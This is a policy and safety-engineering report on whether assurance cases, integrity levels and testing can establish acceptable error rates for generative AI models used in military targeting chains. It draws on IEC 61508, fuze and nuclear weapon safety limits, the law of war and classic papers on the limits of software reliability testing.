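# Whether Assurance Cases Can Be Written for Generative Models in Lethal Decision Chains

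## Assurance cases, integrity levels and generative models in targeting

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Nearly all complex industries with hazardous processes now work under some kind of safety case regime, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for the teams that buy British military equipment.

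Generative models are programs that produce text, images or code from patterns in their training data. Most of those relevant here are large language models, which work on text, or related models that also take images. Armed forces have become interested in using them in the lethal decision chain, the steps by which people and machines find, identify, select and attack a target, from sensor data to the assessment after a strike. Whether anyone can write an assurance case for a model used this way depends partly on the models and partly on what safety engineers accept as proof. The engineering comes first because it is older and has a settled vocabulary.

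### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for military contractors, defines a safety case as an argument and a body of evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for safety in a given application and environment. The case covers procedures and people as well as equipment. A weapon can be safe in this sense because the standard defines an accident as an event that causes *unintended* harm to a person, so a missile that kills the soldier its crew aimed at has not caused an accident. The definition needs some care when a crew strikes a misidentified civilian, because the crew did mean to hit that person. This report uses "wrongful engagement" for an attack on a person or object that the force should have left alone, such as a civilian, a protected site or a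 friendly unit.

A common way to lay out a case separates claims, arguments and evidence. Claims assert that something has a property, as in "the train is safe". Evidence consists of documents and results that establish facts bearing on a claim. An argument is the rule that carries the reader from the facts to the claim, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes it as a bridge between the two. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, has an example that makes this concrete. In its basic guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508*, IEC (2004) describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. An operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, and lifting it cuts the power to the motor and applies a brake. A case for that machine fits in three lines:

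- **Claim:** the blade cannot injure an operator who lifts the cover to clean it.
- **Argument:** once the cover has risen 5 mm, the motor loses power and the brake stops the blade within one second, sooner than a hand can reach it.
- **Evidence:** the circuit diagram, and a log of stopping times from tests on the machine.

The 5 mm and one-second figures come from the IEC. The evidence line is an example of what a manufacturer might supply. If every stopping time in the log comes from a new machine, the log leaves out worn brakes, which may need two seconds. This is a defeater, a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate.

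People who write assurance cases are trying to support a system, which makes them poor judges of its weak points. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter way of writing cases, therefore requires them to search for defeaters (doubts about the case) and document the search. Each defeater must itself be defeated. Either closer analysis shows that the doubt is unfounded (worn brakes also stop the blade in time), or the manufacturer changes the machine or the case, perhaps by adding a date for replacing the brake. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same method to advanced AI and states that if a doubt is left open, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, as does every claim that rests on it, up to the top-level claim.

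The worn brake shows a mismatch between what the evidence covers and what the claim asserts, which *Defeater Cards* (2026) lists among its examples. A critic of any AI assurance case will probably start with an ordinary objection of this type, that the developer tested the model on one sort of material and the user gives it another.

A case need not be complete before anyone uses the equipment. The UK Ministry of Defence lets a project proceed with "caveats", which limit how people may use a system while some safety information is missing. The responsible official must then consider how users will learn of the limits, how to enforce them, and whether the limits create new hazards.

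### Safety functions and integrity levels

The interlock on the blade is a safety function, a system part intended to prevent a hazard or reduce its risk. Engineers use a hazard analysis to determine what the function must do, which here is to stop the blade within a second of the cover rising 5 mm. They then use a risk assessment to determine how reliably it must do so, based on how bad the injury would be and how often operators lift the cover.

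IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that rely on electronics or software, grades that dependability in four safety integrity levels (SILs), from 1, the lowest, to 4, the highest. The second edition, from 2010, is current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third. IEC lists railway signals, crane load indicators and fly-by-wire aircraft controls among the systems the standard covers, along with information-based decision-support tools whose wrong results affect safety. (A later section covers how the standards treat AI.) A SIL applies to a safety function, not to a component or a whole machine. IEC's guide sets SIL 2 for the blade interlock.

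The standard has two scales because some safety functions are called on more often than others. For functions called on no more than once a year, such as a fire pump that may sit idle for years, it uses the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when called on. For functions in frequent or continuous use, it uses the number of dangerous failures per hour. The reason, according to *Concepts and Requirements*, course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, is that when calls are frequent, one will almost certainly arrive before anybody has noticed the fault and made the equipment safe, so a dangerous failure leads more or less directly to a hazardous event.

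| Level | Rarely used functions: probability of failure on demand | Frequent or continuous functions: dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | above 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | above 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
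| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |

The last column is the inverse of the probability of failure on demand. If a function fails one time in 80, it stops 79 of every 80 dangerous events and divides their frequency by 80. In an example from IEC's (2022) overview of the standard, a plant without protection has an accident that kills one person about every ten years. A SIL 1 function with a risk reduction of 80 extends that interval to about 800 years, but does not make the accident less deadly. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes SIL 2 as fewer than one failure in every 100 demands for a rarely used function, and less than one failure a century for one in frequent use.

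Reading from the wrong column can make a system look much safer than it is, and the mistake is easiest to make with software that people consult all day. In the simplest case, the frequency of hazardous events is the probability of failure on demand multiplied by the frequency of demands. Suppose a check screens proposed targets and lets through one in every 1,000 wrong proposals that reach it. On the first scale, which measures the probability of failure on demand, that is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If ten wrong proposals reach the check each day, one gets through every hundred days on average, or about 0.0004 an hour. On the second scale, which measures failures per hour, that is about forty times the limit for even SIL 1, the lowest level.

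### Random failures and systematic faults

IEC 61508 classifies failures such as burnt-out relay contacts and stuck valves as random hardware failures. Ladkin (2018) describes them more bluntly as "your kit breaks" in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers that reproduces the standard's definitions. Nobody can tell when a particular valve will stick, but wear proceeds at fairly steady rates across many valves, so engineers can predict with reasonable accuracy how many will fail in a year.

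The standard treats every other failure as systematic. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the specification, design, software, manufacture or operating procedures. Repair does not usually cure it, because the repaired machine still has the same flaw; someone has to change the design or the procedure. An engineer can reproduce the failure by recreating its cause. For example, the blade machine's control program might go wrong if the operator lifts the cover and presses the start button at the same instant. The machine may run for years before the two actions coincide, but whenever they do, the brake will fail to engage, on this machine and on any other with the same program.

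According to the definitions that Ladkin quotes, engineers can quantify random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not systematic failures, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them. A software fault does have a failure rate in a looser sense, since if one input in a million triggers it, one run in a million fails. That rate depends on the inputs as much as on the program. Engineers call the mix of inputs that a system receives in real use, and their frequencies, its operational profile. When this profile changes, so does the failure rate, even if the code stays the same.

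Faults of this kind account for a large share of real failures. According to the IEC's overview, integrity levels exist because of the importance of these faults. The overview cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems. A bad specification was the primary cause in 44 per cent of them, and more than 60 per cent of the failures were present in the system before it entered service.

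Software gets its SIL mostly from how people developed it. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the failure probabilities in the table mainly cover hardware. For software, the standard has checklists of techniques for specification, design, choice of programming language and testing, and the developer has to show that it used the right ones for the level. A team that has followed the SIL 3 checklist has worked in a way that experienced engineers judge good enough to go with hardware of that grade, but it has not measured a failure rate between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The engineers' judgement may well be sound, but it concerns software that people specified and wrote line by line.

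### From sensor to strike

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature by Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm in war, divides the lethal decision chain into six stages. The scheme is simplified and does not follow any particular state's doctrine.

1. **Sensors and data.** Satellites, drones, cameras and phones produce raw records, and software scans them for anything unusual.
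2. **Surveillance.** Analysts and software watch a place or person more closely, for instance by logging every phone that enters a marked area and intercepting its messages.
3. **Intelligence and identification.** Analysts work out who or what they are looking at, and whether it belongs to the enemy.
4. **Selection.** Someone with authority accepts the person or object as a target.
5. **Strike.** A force attacks it.
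6. **Post-strike assessment.** Analysts establish what the attack hit and whom it harmed.

Airwars illustrates the stages with an invented attack. A phone enters the watched area around a disused community centre and sends a text message in a regional dialect. The duty translator is unavailable, so the analyst relies on a machine translation, and the words "launching soon" trigger an emergency protocol. Registration data link the phone to a thirty-year-old man. A scoring program rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, which is the threshold. Because the threat now counts as imminent, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes machine-translated social media posts. The analyst looks at only part of it before confirming the score.

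The story is made up, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen. It does show, as a list of stages would not, how one doubtful translation counts against the man and also, through the emergency protocol, helps to take away the time in which somebody might have caught the mistake. Much of the software in the story is non-generative machine learning, which scans the satellite images, computes the score and recognises the trucks. Language models translate and help to sort the posts.

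### Three uses

A generative model can be used at different points in this chain, and an assurance case for its use at one point provides little evidence about its use at another. Three uses serve as test cases in the following sections.

The first is **a model that summarises intelligence**. In the second and third stages, it condenses intercepts, reports and translated posts into a page that an analyst has time to read. It is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides. An invented detail in a summary does no harm by itself, but it becomes dangerous when people later in the chain rely on it and no one checks the original. Boulanin (2025) wrote *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* as a policy note for an international commission on military AI. He expected uses such as intelligence analysis to arrive well before uses in weapons,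 and cited reports that these earlier uses had already begun.

**A model that nominates targets for human approval** belongs to the fourth stage. Its output is a name, a place or a list, perhaps with reasons, and a person accepts or rejects each entry. That approval is, or should be, a safety function, because it is meant to stop a wrong nomination from becoming a strike. IEC's guide counts a human operator's critical actions as part of the safety-related system. Guidance on control systems from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives failure rates for such actions in industrial plants. In a well-designed system, an operator typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to one in 100, the lowest rate HSE allows anyone to claim. Those operators respond to alarms about pressure and temperature, so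 the figures should not be applied directly to an officer reading a target file, but they show how little credit safety engineers give to a person as the last barrier.

The third use is **a model that directs a weapon without approval of each attack**. A commander sets bounds in advance, such as the types of target, the area and the duration, and the model runs the chain from identification to strike. According to Boulanin, generative models in such a weapon could turn a spoken order into instructions that a machine can execute, interpret a scene with people in it, and revise the plan when circumstances change. The system could also misinterpret the order and do something the commander never intended, or fail to recognise a surrender. No person checks for errors before each attack, so any safety function has to lie in the model itself or in limits that engineers build around it.

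### How a generative model produces output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, often partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, so a summary of a thousand tokens takes a thousand steps. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model. A training program set these numbers, rather than developers writing them by hand, by adjusting them gradually until the model's predictions fitted an enormous collection of text. Further training then pushed the model towards the sort of answers that people wanted. Models that take images first convert them into numbers of the same general kind as those used for text, then process them in the same way.

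Nothing in that basic loop checks the growing sentence against the facts. Usually the likely continuation is also the true one, which is why the models are useful. When the two differ, the model may produce a hallucination, which is output that reads like a statement of fact but is false or has no basis in the material supplied. If reports of a certain type nearly always name a military unit, a model summarising one that names no unit may invent a plausible name, in a sentence as fluent as the rest. Developers add further stages, such as document searches or long passages of intermediate reasoning, to make hallucinations rarer, but experiments are needed to measure how rare they have become.

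Under IEC 61508, a hallucination is a systematic failure because no hardware has broken. It is a slightly unusual one, since the same input may produce an error on one run and a correct answer on the next, so the input raises the probability of failure without causing it every time. Otherwise it fits the category closely. Restarting the program does not remove the cause, and every copy of the model has the same weakness, so asking a second copy to check the first gives less protection than it seems to.

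### The difficulty

The IEC's method starts from a function that engineers can specify and a failure rate they can bound. For example, "Stop the blade within one second when the cover rises 5 mm" has few relevant inputs and one correct response. The inputs to "Summarise these intercepts without misleading the analyst" could be anything people in a war zone write or say, and there is no single correct response, because two competent officers could disagree about whether a given summary misleads.

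The model's generality causes a second problem. Under IEC rules, when a system carries out several safety functions, the whole system must meet the strictest integrity level among them unless the functions are sufficiently independent. A single language model might use the same weights to translate, summarise and nominate targets, and it is hard to see what independence between those functions could mean.

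NTNU's notes give three conditions for treating a component as simple and well understood: its failure modes are well defined, its behaviour under fault conditions is completely determinable, and dependable data support its maker's claimed failure rates. A generative model in a targeting role meets none of them. Most complex software also fails them, and for such software the standard relies on disciplined construction instead. This is much harder to apply to a trained model, because nobody designed its parameters individually and a reviewer cannot check them against a specification. Boulanin observed in April 2025 that even the creators of such models often struggle to explain their behaviour, that formal methods for evaluating their reliability were lacking, and that tests cannot cover every situation a system may face in the field.

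None of this rules out an assurance case. Its author might try to bound the model's error rate on one narrow task, or might accept that the model will err and assign the safety function to a person or simpler software that can block a wrong output. Either approach requires deciding which errors are dangerous and how many are tolerable.

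## What counts as a dangerous failure and how rare it must be

The maker of the blade machine can claim that it will not injure an operator, but nobody can claim that a targeting system harms no one, because armed forces want it to kill people. The top claim of its assurance case has to separate the harm that the force intends from unintended harm, and set a limit on the latter.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, uses the term "unintended engagement" for a dangerous failure. It means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A weapon that never fires would not meet the directive's standard, because the glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements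 to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable". Senior officials who review a new autonomous weapon must check that its testing was consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, and they judge how much testing that requires.

Like the British definition of an accident, this one depends on intention, so it fits badly when a commander orders a strike on a misidentified civilian. "Wrongful engagement" covers that case without a need to establish the commander's intent, which makes it a better basis for a top claim.

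### Wrongful engagements, escalation and missed threats

At least two other failures matter. One is unintended escalation, in which a false report or mistaken attack draws a state into a larger conflict than its leaders chose. The other is a missed threat, in which the system overlooks a real attacker, and the attacker kills soldiers or civilians who might have lived.

Reducing wrongful engagements can increase missed threats. Suppose a model scores 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are hostile, and flags those above a threshold. At a threshold of seven out of ten, it flags 45 hostile vehicles and 20 harmless ones. At nine, it flags 30 hostile vehicles and two harmless ones. The stricter setting flags 18 fewer harmless vehicles but misses 15 more hostile ones. A better model could reduce both errors, but whoever sets the threshold for a given model has to trade one against the other. Escalation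 involves the same trade-off, since a filter strict enough to remove nearly all false warnings of a missile attack will probably remove or delay some true ones.

Nuclear weapon designers have long called this the "Always/Never" problem. A warhead must always work when a leader orders its use and never otherwise, but each added safety device is one more part that could stop it from working. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a paper by Weaver, an engineer at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, describes a dispute over this in the late 1950s. Sandia's engineers wanted extra sensing switches on missile warheads, and the Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable.

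An assurance case needs a limit on each kind of failure, because a developer judged only on wrongful engagements could pass by building a model that flags almost nothing. For a model that nominates targets, the top claim might be: "Used against armoured vehicles in this area for these 100 days, the model's errors will cause no more than one wrongful engagement, and the model will miss no more than a stated share of the vehicles." For a model that summarises intelligence, the claim would have to cover facts that the model invents or omits in summaries used for targeting decisions, and these errors are harder to count.

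### Limits that weapon engineers already use

Engineers have set numerical limits on weapon safety failures for decades, mostly for unintended explosions. The US Department of Defense design standard *MIL-STD-1316E* limits how often the safety system of a fuze, the device that sets off a munition, may fail. Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence, no more than one fuze in a million may arm or go off. Inside a launch tube, the limit is one in 10,000 for arming and one in a million for going off. Between leaving the tube and reaching a safe distance, no more than one in 1,000 may arm, and the rate of explosions must be as low as practical. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a US Army briefing, gives the same figures and cites the 2017 revision of the standard.

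The fuze limits apply only up to that safe distance, or to the point where friendly forces no longer need protection. They protect the crew that fires a shell and do not cover whom it hits.

The first proposed limits on the chance of accidental nuclear detonation varied widely. According to Weaver, one early US military study assumed that the public would accept accidental explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum chance of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, agencies were quoting probabilities without making clear whether these covered one weapon or all of them, or a year or a lifetime. Some agencies calculated the chance of an explosion given an accident, while others included the chance of the accident itself.

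In a letter of March 1968, quoted in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), the senior defence official Carl Walske set two limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation. In normal storage and operation, the chance that faulty components cause one must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a lightning strike, the chance must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure. Both limits apply before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, which in a missile warhead was the acceleration of launch. US weapon designers still work to essentially the same "Walske criteria".

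Engineers do not confirm such figures by testing. Wolfgang notes that verifying a failure probability of one in a million would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the laboratories would ever produce for the weapons themselves. Engineers instead build separate protections, each of which fails at most once in 1,000 cases, and multiply the probabilities. Two such protections give one in a million and three give one in a billion, if they fail independently. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex. The protections are also physical and fairly simple. In one of them, a component that the weapon needs to detonate melts in a fire well before the barriers around it give way. Engineers can therefore predict the outcome without foreseeing the particular fire, but nothing comparable is known for the errors of a language model.

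### A proposed limit for accidental launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose applying this approach to AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and order launches. Their precedent is civil nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark for reactors of less than one large radioactive release per million years of operation. Regulators have since moved towards setting the required result and letting designers choose how to achieve it. Saltini and Pan suggest that nuclear-armed states could agree on a similar objective, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10,000,000 a year. They argue that promising to keep a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, because it doesn't limit how often the human and the machine will go wrong together.

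To compare a system with the limit, an analyst would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts from one fault and branches at each protection. The tree that Saltini and Pan describe starts with an AI system that hallucinates data about a threat:

1. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically.
2. Human operators may check the data against the original early-warning source.
3. If both protections fail, the false data travel onward, and recommendations for a strike follow from them.

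The risk from this fault is the probability that it occurs and every protection fails. The analyst repeats the calculation for other starting faults and compares the total with the limit. If the total is too high, designers must remove some uses of AI or strengthen the protections.

The article contains no probabilities, but invented ones illustrate how demanding the limit is. Suppose the AI hallucinates a threat once in ten years, the redundant systems miss one such case in 1,000, and the operators miss one in ten. The result is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 100,000 a year. That is a hundred times the proposed limit, from a single type of fault. The operators' miss rate also has to be the rate for people who have just seen the redundant systems accept the false data. They are likely to be less suspicious than operators in an ordinary test, and an analyst who overlooks this will underestimate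 the total.

Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods deal poorly with human and organisational factors. They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think trying is still worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own.

| Failure | Highest permitted probability | Counted per |
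|---|---|---|
| Fuze arms or goes off before the arming sequence starts | 1 in 1,000,000 | fuze |
| Nuclear weapon detonates in normal conditions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | weapon lifetime |
| Nuclear weapon detonates in abnormal conditions | 1 in 1,000,000 | accident or exposure |
| Accidental nuclear launch (proposal only) | 1 in 10,000,000 | year |

An army with ten million fuzes that all meet the one-in-a-million limit could still have ten arm or explode too early. A wrongful engagement is usually an attack that someone ordered on bad information. Neither the fuze standard nor the Walske criteria cover such attacks. The US directive on autonomy does, but it sets no numerical limit.

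### The law of war

The law of war governs mistaken attacks directly, but it too sets no error rate. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, quotes its two main requirements. An attacker must do "everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are not civilian, and must refrain from an attack if the expected civilian loss would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Breeze adds that the standard for precautions is not absolute.

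Rules of engagement also require positive identification, which *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, explains as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is legitimate. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) rejects the idea of a single threshold at which an attacker is certain enough, partly because it does not reflect how forces choose targets in practice. This is a reason not to read "reasonable certainty" as a fixed figure, such as 90 or 95 per cent, and design to that.

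A more basic obstacle to turning the law into a failure rate is that lawyers judge a particular decision by what the attacker knew and could have done at the time, while a failure rate counts outcomes over many decisions. A commander who makes every feasible check and still hits a civilian may have complied with the law, while one who skips an easy check may have broken it even if the software is right 99,999 times in 100,000. An assurance case therefore has to argue for legal compliance separately from its numerical claim.

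### Who may set the number

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that democratic bodies should decide how much risk from military AI is acceptable. They say AI companies have been making that decision themselves while governments leave it open, and they also accuse the companies of redefining the safety case.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the quantitative analysis of risk, separated the size of a risk, which experts can estimate, from its acceptability, which depends on what people value. On what Starr called an individual scale of value, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people each disabled for a day, though the total time lost is the same. Starr thought that autocratic governments and military organisations rely too heavily on a societal scale, to preserve the regime,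 and that democracies use a mixture. On this view, the technologist's role in a democracy ends with the estimate. Starr did recommend an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in routine living, but left others to adopt or refuse it.

The argument is strong on conflicts of interest, since a company that sells a model gains from a loose limit. It is less convincing as a description of how weapon limits came about. Walske chaired a committee of military and civilian officials, and the earlier study assumed what the public would accept. These precedents support having government officials, rather than developers, set the limit, but they involved little of the public deliberation that Khlaaf and Myers West want.

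Voting also fails to represent most of the people at risk, because most of those a wrong nomination might kill are civilians of another country. Khlaaf and Myers West list "to whom safety is afforded" among the questions to settle, and they expect that societies may need years or decades to agree on such limits. Until then, whoever writes an assurance case can at least name the official who accepted the limit and give that official's reasons.

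### Human performance as the yardstick

Requiring only that the model do at least as well as the people who now do the job might avoid this problem. Analysts and pilots also misidentify people. If a model did so less often, a limit far beyond human ability would keep it out of use, and more civilians would be killed. A similar claim in the debate over autonomous weapons is that machines will target more accurately than people ever have. Bo (2025) disputes that claim and argues that the comparison between humans and weapons is itself flawed.

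Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a measure. They argue that AI systems fail in ways that differ distinctly and unpredictably from human failures, and researchers on self-driving cars have found flaws in the human performance figures used to excuse unreliable software. They also say that safety engineering deals with the harm a system does while pursuing its purpose, whatever that is, so a machine that replaces a person still needs the same analysis as any other hazardous machine.

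The volume of nominations is a further reason for caution. If a model errs half as often per nomination as an analyst but produces a hundred times as many nominations, it produces fifty times as many wrong ones. Every copy of the model may also make the same errors, whereas analysts differ. The human error rate, if it has been measured, is still useful as a minimum standard. A model that does worse than the present analysts on the same material should be rejected, but doing better does not show that its remaining errors are tolerable.

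### A thousand nominations a day

Suppose a model nominates 1,000 targets a day for 100 days, and the responsible official will accept at most one wrongful strike caused by the model's errors. Suppose also that every nomination leads to a strike unless something stops it. The model makes 100,000 nominations, so without other protections its error rate must be no higher than one in 100,000.

This would give one wrongful strike on average. If errors occur independently, about a quarter of such campaigns would have two or more. To be 95 per cent sure of no more than one wrongful strike, an official would need a rate of about one in 280,000. The average is enough to illustrate the result of looking up the requirement in the table of safety integrity levels.

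One in 100,000 is the strictest edge of SIL 4, the highest level, if it is read as a probability of failure on demand. But one failure in 100 days, or 2,400 hours, is about 0.0004 an hour, which is some forty times too frequent even for SIL 1. The same requirement therefore looks nearly unattainable when measured per demand, but too lax for any SIL when measured per hour.

This is partly because the per-demand scale is meant for rarely used functions. A function that fails once in 100,000 demands fails about once in 100,000 years if it is used once a year, but about once in 100 days if it is used 1,000 times a day.

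The hourly scale is not quite right for a language model either. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* explains the scale's purpose with the example of a protective device that breaks about once in 25 years. Staff test the device every year, and on average it is out of order 2 per cent of the time. If it faces 100 dangerous events a year, multiplying 100 by 2 per cent gives two accidents a year, which cannot be right for a device that breaks once in 25 years. When a device faces dangerous events this often, the accident rate can be no higher than its breakdown rate, so engineers should use failures per hour.

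King's reasoning suits equipment that works until it breaks and then stays broken until repaired. A language model may get one nomination wrong and the next right, so its errors do increase with the number of nominations. The useful measure is errors per nomination together with the number of nominations, and the table has no column for that.

Giving the model a SIL is also a category mistake, because a SIL grades a safety function, not a component. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) describes an analysis under the standard as starting with inherently hazardous equipment and its controls, then determining how much of the risk the safety functions must remove. A model that nominates targets belongs with the hazardous equipment and its controls, because it is the source of wrong nominations. A SIL would apply to the function that stops those nominations.

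The standard does permit a control system that can cause trouble for the protections without being a protection itself. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To ...*, a help page from a maker of industrial controls, reproduces the IEC's summary of the conditions:

- The designers allow for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ an hour.
- They demonstrate that the system achieves the rate they have allowed for.
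- They determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
- They keep it separate from, and independent of, every safety-related system.

The model in the example meets the first condition, because 0.0004 an hour is well above 10⁻⁵. The other conditions are much harder to meet. The developers would still have to demonstrate the rate and list the ways the model might dangerously mislead someone. The check on the model's nominations would be of doubtful independence if it were also informed by another copy of the model or by the same intelligence summary.

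Once protections enter the calculation, the model may err more often:

| Share of wrong nominations that other protections stop | Errors the model may make |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| 9 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 999 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

If the protections stop 99 in 100 errors, a model that errs once in 1,000 nominations makes 100 errors over the campaign, and one of them leads to a strike. One error in 1,000 is a much easier target to reach than one in 100,000. But the protections must stop 99 in 100 of the errors this model makes, including wrong nominations that look entirely plausible, and only experiments can indicate whether human approvers come close to that rate.

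US Army fuze engineers sometimes give software no credit for reliability. Redington explains that an analyst may assume a complicated path in the design fails every time, if another protection is reliable enough by itself to meet the limit, and calls a software-controlled trigger a perfect example. The analyst then doesn't have to estimate the software's failure rate. In the targeting example, the equivalent assumption is that every nomination is wrong, so the protections would have to stop all but one in 100,000. HSE doesn't allow anyone to claim a failure rate better than one in 100 for an operator in an industrial plant.

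## What testing can prove about rare errors

The obvious way to support a claim that a model errs no more than once in 1,000 nominations is to test it on cases with known answers and count its mistakes. A short formula gives the number of cases needed, which is practical for a limit like this one. It is harder to tell how well the results predict the model's error rate in a war.

### How many tests a claim needs

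Suppose a model errs on each case with probability p, and an error on one case makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely. It gets one case right with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually ask for a run so long that a model with error rate p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing it:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

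To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model errs less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need it to get all 2,995 test cases right. A model with an error rate of one in 1,000 or higher would fail such a test at least 95 times in 100. The 95 per cent confidence does not mean that a model that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

Allowing one error requires a longer run, because it makes a bad model more likely to pass a run of any given length. For small p, the formula gives about 3/p tests if the testers allow no errors and 4.7/p if they allow one.

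| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed with no errors | Tests needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

Testers have to choose how many errors they will allow before they start. If they plan 299 tests with no errors allowed, but extend the run to 473 when they see one error, a model that errs once in 100 cases gets a second chance to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

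A model's error rate also has to be far below the limit for it to pass reliably. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 cases without an error, a model must err only about once in 28,000 cases.

In the running example of 1,000 nominations a day for 100 days, the model can be allowed at most one error per 100,000 nominations if nothing else stops its mistakes. Supporting a claim that it meets this limit would take about 300,000 error-free tests, three times as many cases as the campaign will produce. If an analyst needs an hour to establish the right answer for each test, that work alone would take 150 people about a year.

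If other protections stop 99 in 100 wrong nominations, the limit for the model is one in 1,000, and the 2,995 answers take one analyst about 18 months. The testers must also show that the protections work, which requires 299 wrong nominations, all of them stopped. About 3,300 tests then replace 300,000, although two claims at 95 per cent confidence give only 90 per cent confidence that both are true. A model this accurate makes so few errors that the testers would have to invent most of the 299, and people may catch an invented error more easily than a real one.

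### The classic limits

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli made the best-known argument that testing cannot support the strictest reliability claims. They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Testers with one copy of the system would wait on average more than 1.1 million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

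Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated their million-year figure for a system that takes ten inputs a second, like a flight controller. Testing is much faster for a system that takes inputs rarely. If it takes one input a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.32 years. A model that nominates 1,000 targets a day is closer to this second case, because it takes an input about every minute and a half, and its developer can test many copies at once. But Butler and Finelli also warned that somebody has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program and, for a targeting model, is nearly all of the work.

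Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion and the software runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of a billion more.

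They also showed why finding and fixing errors brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the total running time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. A developer who retrains a language model on each batch of errors can expect similar diminishing returns.

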